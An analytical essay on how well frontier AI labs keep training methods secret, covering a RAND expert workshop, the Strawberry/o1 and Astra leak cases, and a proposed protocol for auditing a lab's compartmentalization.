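A theft can go unnoticed for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden plaque with a listening device inside. American intelligence didn't find it until 1952, so a count of known leaks in 1951 would not have included it. Companies also keep some thefts to themselves, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 breach of its staff forum.

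A count of known leaks can make the worse lab look more secure. Suppose one lab loses 10 secrets a year and notices six, while another loses 20 and notices two. The second lab appears three times as secure but loses twice as many secrets. The number of leaks reported in the press also depends on how many journalists cover the company.

### What 20 experts told RAND

Because there is so little data on actual leaks, RAND asked specialists for their judgment. It held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten others took part in asynchronously. Two weeks beforehand, RAND sent out worksheets on how feasible each attack would be and how well various defenses would work, so participants could answer before hearing each other's opinions. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Later they asked participants and people from the Frontier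 Model Forum to comment on a draft.

For each kind of attack, the experts answered yes or no on whether an attacker of a given strength could carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought the attack was feasible, not that they thought it was easy or common. An attack that all 20 experts think would just barely work should get the top score, while one that 12 think is trivial and eight think is impossible should score lower.

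The researchers then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attacker's perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defenses. For example, if an attack scores 4 and the defenses at the matching security level score 2, that level is probably too weak. If the scores are reversed, the level may be stricter than necessary. RAND used these gaps to adjust its five levels.

The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs with a $1,000 budget. These included using exposed passwords and keys, finding misconfigured systems, exploiting former employees, tricking current ones, and tampering with software that the lab downloads. These attacks work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. The experts thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for the two weakest kinds of attacker.

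Only three of the 20 experts specialized in human intelligence, so the group didn't rank it as their top concern just to promote their own field. The experts agreed that compartments were needed, but disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest levels outweighed the drawbacks.

These ratings are useful for deciding what to check first, but they are weak evidence that compartments work. The experts didn't try to break into a lab or compare leaks at labs with and without compartments. The sample is also small. If 14 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, the share among all similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly 90 percent, even if RAND had picked the 20 at random. And the experts judged defenses as described on paper, but staff at a real lab may ignore an excellent policy.

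### Strawberry: ten months of partial secrecy

Real projects are a better test, provided we distinguish between leaks of a project's name, the idea behind it, and a working recipe. Rivals who learn the name know only that the project exists. If they learn the idea, they know what to try, and if they get the recipe, they can skip most of the experiments.

According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI's reasoning project existed under the name Q* by November 2023 and produced o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Reuters published the name Q* that month in 2023 and reported that the system could solve school-level math problems. In July 2024, Reuters published the newer codename, Strawberry, and reported that the project was meant to improve reasoning. One Reuters source compared the method to one Stanford researchers published in 2022, in which a model learns from its own reasoning whenever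 that reasoning leads to a correct answer.

A competent rival could therefore have made a good guess at the general idea two months before the release. The press had not published the details, such as which problems OpenAI trained the model on, how it scored the answers, how much computing power it used, or what had failed. Rivals also didn't know how well the method worked at scale. That may have been the most valuable secret, because they could have used it to decide whether to spend heavily on the idea.

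When OpenAI released o1, it said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer. It kept the training recipe secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. A little over four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper on training its own reasoning model, R1, with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's paper doesn't show that anyone leaked OpenAI's recipe. DeepSeek could have started from the press reports, from o1 itself or from its own earlier research, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the two recipes are. No rival released a comparable model before o1, so the tent seems to have protected the recipe for at least ten months, although the name and part of the idea got out. The tent became much less useful once customers could see what the model did.

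### Astra: a leak two days before release

OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in Astra became public in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article appeared on the night of September 1, 2026, according to Reece's blog post *Astra* (2026), published the next day. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on September 2 in the company's first public comment, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

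OpenAI's own disclosure was partial. Kahn reported that several of its researchers said they had limited looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. But the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention recurrent depth, and neither does its shorter *Safety overview* (2026). On September 9, Raschka (2026) was still writing about architecture "rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

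The leak may have shortened OpenAI's secrecy about Astra's design by far more than two days. Outsiders who had used Astra for a week still couldn't confirm how it worked, so without the article the design might have stayed hidden for months.

Responding to the leak also gave rivals new information. Pachocki wrote that the computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to a translation in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). Depth here means the number of layers of computation that have to run one after another, so if GPT-4 had 100, for example, Astra would have fewer than 200, counting repeats. Pachocki wanted to calm fears that models were becoming impossible to monitor, but he gave competitors an upper limit on how much looping OpenAI had used.

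Rivals already knew the general technique. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's essay, traces looped designs to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and describes newer examples, including ByteDance's Ouro. The Chinese company Zhipu had named looped transformers as a priority in its 2026 interim report and finished its first experiments, according to 中财网's *GPT-6 Astra启用Loop Transformer 算力与AI安全迎新催* (2026). This brief market report is not a strong source, but if it is right, at least one competitor was probably already working on the idea.

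The leak also came with a disputed claim that looping makes a model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed this to the model's greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes", Gizmodo reported. A rival would therefore learn that OpenAI had tried looping, but not whether looping had made the model harder to monitor.

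| What outsiders learned | Strawberry (o1) | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Name | November 2023 (Q*) and July 2024 (Strawberry), from the press | August 2026, from OpenAI |
| Idea | Partly in July 2024, two months before release | September 1, 2026, two days before release |
| How well the model performed | September 2024, at release | September 3, 2026, at release, though not how much looping had contributed |
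| OpenAI's working recipe | Not published at release; DeepSeek published its own in January 2025 | Not published at release |

It's unclear whether the Astra leak was a failure of compartmentalization, because nobody has publicly identified the source. Reece wondered whether OpenAI had leaked the story on purpose to get controversial news out early. He offered no evidence, but if he was right, compartmentalization worked.

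The number of people who knew about the design is also unknown. At the leak rate assumed earlier, a group of 1,000 is about seven times as likely as a group of 30 to have a leak within a year. A single leak is therefore some evidence that too many people knew, but even a well-run compartment will occasionally have one.

### Few secrets, or badly kept ones

People who follow the labs closely disagree about how much there is to protect. Buck and Anders write that AI companies don't have "that much secret sauce". The main evidence for Buck, who works outside the labs but often talks to their staff, is that models with downloadable weights aren't far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He would expect a wider gap if the closed labs had many decisive methods.

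He concedes in a footnote that many of these developers probably used distillation, so their models may perform nearly as well as the leaders' even if their methods are much worse. One commenter on the post believes that labs have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more information flows between labs than from labs to open developers. Another agrees with Buck and attributes the leading labs' advantage mostly to computing power.

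In 2024, Aschenbrenner took nearly the opposite view in Situational Awareness. He thought the labs' methods would be decisive and their security was very poor, and he warned that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China's government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but nobody outside the governments and companies involved can say whether he was right. Chinese labs have stayed competitive, but they could have done so through theft, distillation, published research or their own discoveries.

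Rivals that stay close behind are therefore poor evidence for either side, because we would expect to see them whether labs had few important secrets or had many and kept losing them.

More specific evidence could separate the two explanations. If a rival's code had the same arbitrary setting as the original lab's, or the same odd mistake, copying would be much more likely than rediscovery. A rival adopting a method before anyone could have inferred it from a product would also suggest a leak. If rivals that hire many of a lab's former employees catch up faster than equally well-funded rivals that don't, that would suggest departing employees take valuable know-how with them. The commenter's impression that information mostly flows between labs fits this pattern, since researchers often move between them.

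The o1 case suggests that each side is right about some secrets. Most techniques probably give a lab only a short lead, but an occasional one is very valuable. A lab that can't tell in advance which are valuable will either restrict too much or fail to protect a valuable one.

Aschenbrenner's description of security is also out of date. OpenAI has since moved much of its most sensitive work into separate repositories and reduced standing access. Before releasing Astra, it encrypted the model's checkpoints and tightened access to them, according to the system card. This should also help hide the architecture, but encryption can't stop someone who already knows the design from describing it to a reporter.

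More recent accounts are mixed. The latest complaints about OpenAI's shared repository date from November 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were more optimistic about the labs' basic measures, but they didn't inspect any lab. The embedded assessments that Apollo Research and Transluce have described concern how OpenAI's models behave, not which employees can learn how the company trains them.

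### How an assessor could test a lab

An independent assessor with the lab's cooperation could find out much more than the press can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend attempted break-ins at ISL4, but a fuller test would also cover the people and the informal habits that worried their experts most.

The assessor should choose which secrets to test, perhaps by drawing three at random from the lab's inventory, because the lab would be tempted to offer its best-guarded ones. At least one should be short enough to explain in a sentence. A lab without an inventory has already failed. The assessor doesn't have to learn the methods, because a cleared employee can run the searches while the assessor watches and records the numbers.

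An assessor can test compartmentalization by comparing the people on the access list for a secret method with everyone who can open any copy of it. Suppose the list has 30 names but 85 people can open a copy. Of the 55 who aren't on the list, 20 are administrators, 15 know the key to a service account, and 20 have access that nobody can explain.

This count misses people who have only heard about the method. To include them, the assessor could show 100 employees from outside the compartment five equally plausible descriptions and ask which is real. If none of them knew, about 20 would guess correctly. If 38 pick the right one, roughly 23 of them knew, because about 15 of the other 77 would have guessed correctly. With a sample of only 100, the true share among all employees outside the compartment could be from about 11 to 34 percent, but even 11 percent would be a bad result for a method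 that only 30 people are cleared to know. The lab should use this test only for methods it is about to publish, because one of the five descriptions is real.

**An assessor can test whether compartment owners refuse unnecessary requests for access.** With a senior manager's permission, 20 employees ask for access their work doesn't require, giving plausible reasons. The owners don't know which requests are tests. Another 20 employees make genuine requests at the same time, because otherwise an owner could get a perfect score by refusing everyone, which would halt research. Even if the owners refuse all 20 unnecessary requests, they might approve up to about 14 percent of such requests in the long run, so the assessor should repeat the test.

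To test a compartment, the assessor and the compartment's owner write a fake training recipe with a codename that appears nowhere else, and store it with the real recipes. Someone without clearance then searches for the codename and asks the company's AI assistant about it. Neither the search nor the assistant should reveal anything about the recipe.

Next, an employee who has agreed to help sends the fake recipe to a test account outside the company in three forms: an exact copy, a copy in a different file format, and a paraphrase. The monitoring software should catch the exact copy, and preferably the reformatted one too, since Linwei Ding changed the form of Google's files before uploading them. It will probably miss the paraphrase, which shows the limits of such software more than any fault in the compartment. The assessor should delete the fake recipe afterwards so that no engineer later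 wastes computing time trying it.

**Leavers' accounts.** This check takes little effort, and the RAND ratings suggest doing it early. The assessor compares a list of everyone who left or changed teams in the past year against active accounts, chat channels and repositories. Software can check the whole list, so sampling is unnecessary. The assessor should also check whether the lab replaced the keys these people knew, because a service account key can keep working long after a leaver's personal account is closed.

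A lab can test its compartments by giving a team of friendly hackers an ordinary member's account in one of them and two weeks to see what else they can open. Starting inside saves time and tests whether the compartments limit the damage from a break-in, as they are meant to. The hackers should also try phoning colleagues and asking for help, provided the lab has told staff that such tests take place. They can then repeat the exercise with an administrator's account. An integrator's account opens several compartments by design, so the assessor should record how much of the whole recipe it exposes.

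An assessor can find workarounds by asking staff how they got information the last time they needed something from another team. This is better than asking whether they follow the rules, because most will say yes. If 25 employees describe 40 exchanges with other teams in the past month and the official log contains only ten of them, three-quarters went around the system. The assessor should promise not to pass on names, and should ask why people avoided the official route, since the cause may be a slow approval process, which is easier to fix than carelessness.

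The lab and the assessor should agree on what counts as failure before the assessment starts. The limits below are judgment calls, suitable for a lab that wants to protect its methods from its own staff and from criminal groups.

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Count of people | Anyone can open the full method without a recorded approval, or the lab can't produce the count within a week |
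| Requests without a need | Owners grant more than one of 20 |
| Marked documents | Search or the AI assistant reveals the fake recipe to someone without clearance, or an exact copy leaves without an alert |
| Leavers' accounts | Anyone who has left, or moved to a job that doesn't need it, can still open restricted material |
| Attack on one compartment | An ordinary member's account leads to another compartment's method |
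| Interviews | More than a quarter of the exchanges that staff describe went around the official system |

A lab shouldn't average these results, because a thief needs only one way in. If the lab passes five tests but a former employee's key still opens the training repository, the secret is exposed.

The lab can also check how long its secrets have lasted. It would list every method it restricted two years ago, whether or not it leaked, and record when each first appeared in the press, a rival's paper or a rival's product. Outsiders might know of two leaks from a list of 12 methods, while the lab might find that rivals had published five within six months and that four still seem to be unknown outside. This review would miss rivals who use a stolen method quietly, but it would at least include the methods that stayed secret.

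The lab should make the same list for methods it left open to all its researchers. It should compare methods of similar value, because rivals may be trying hardest to find the restricted ones. If the restricted methods stayed exclusive no longer than the open ones, the compartments didn't work, even if the lab passed all six tests.
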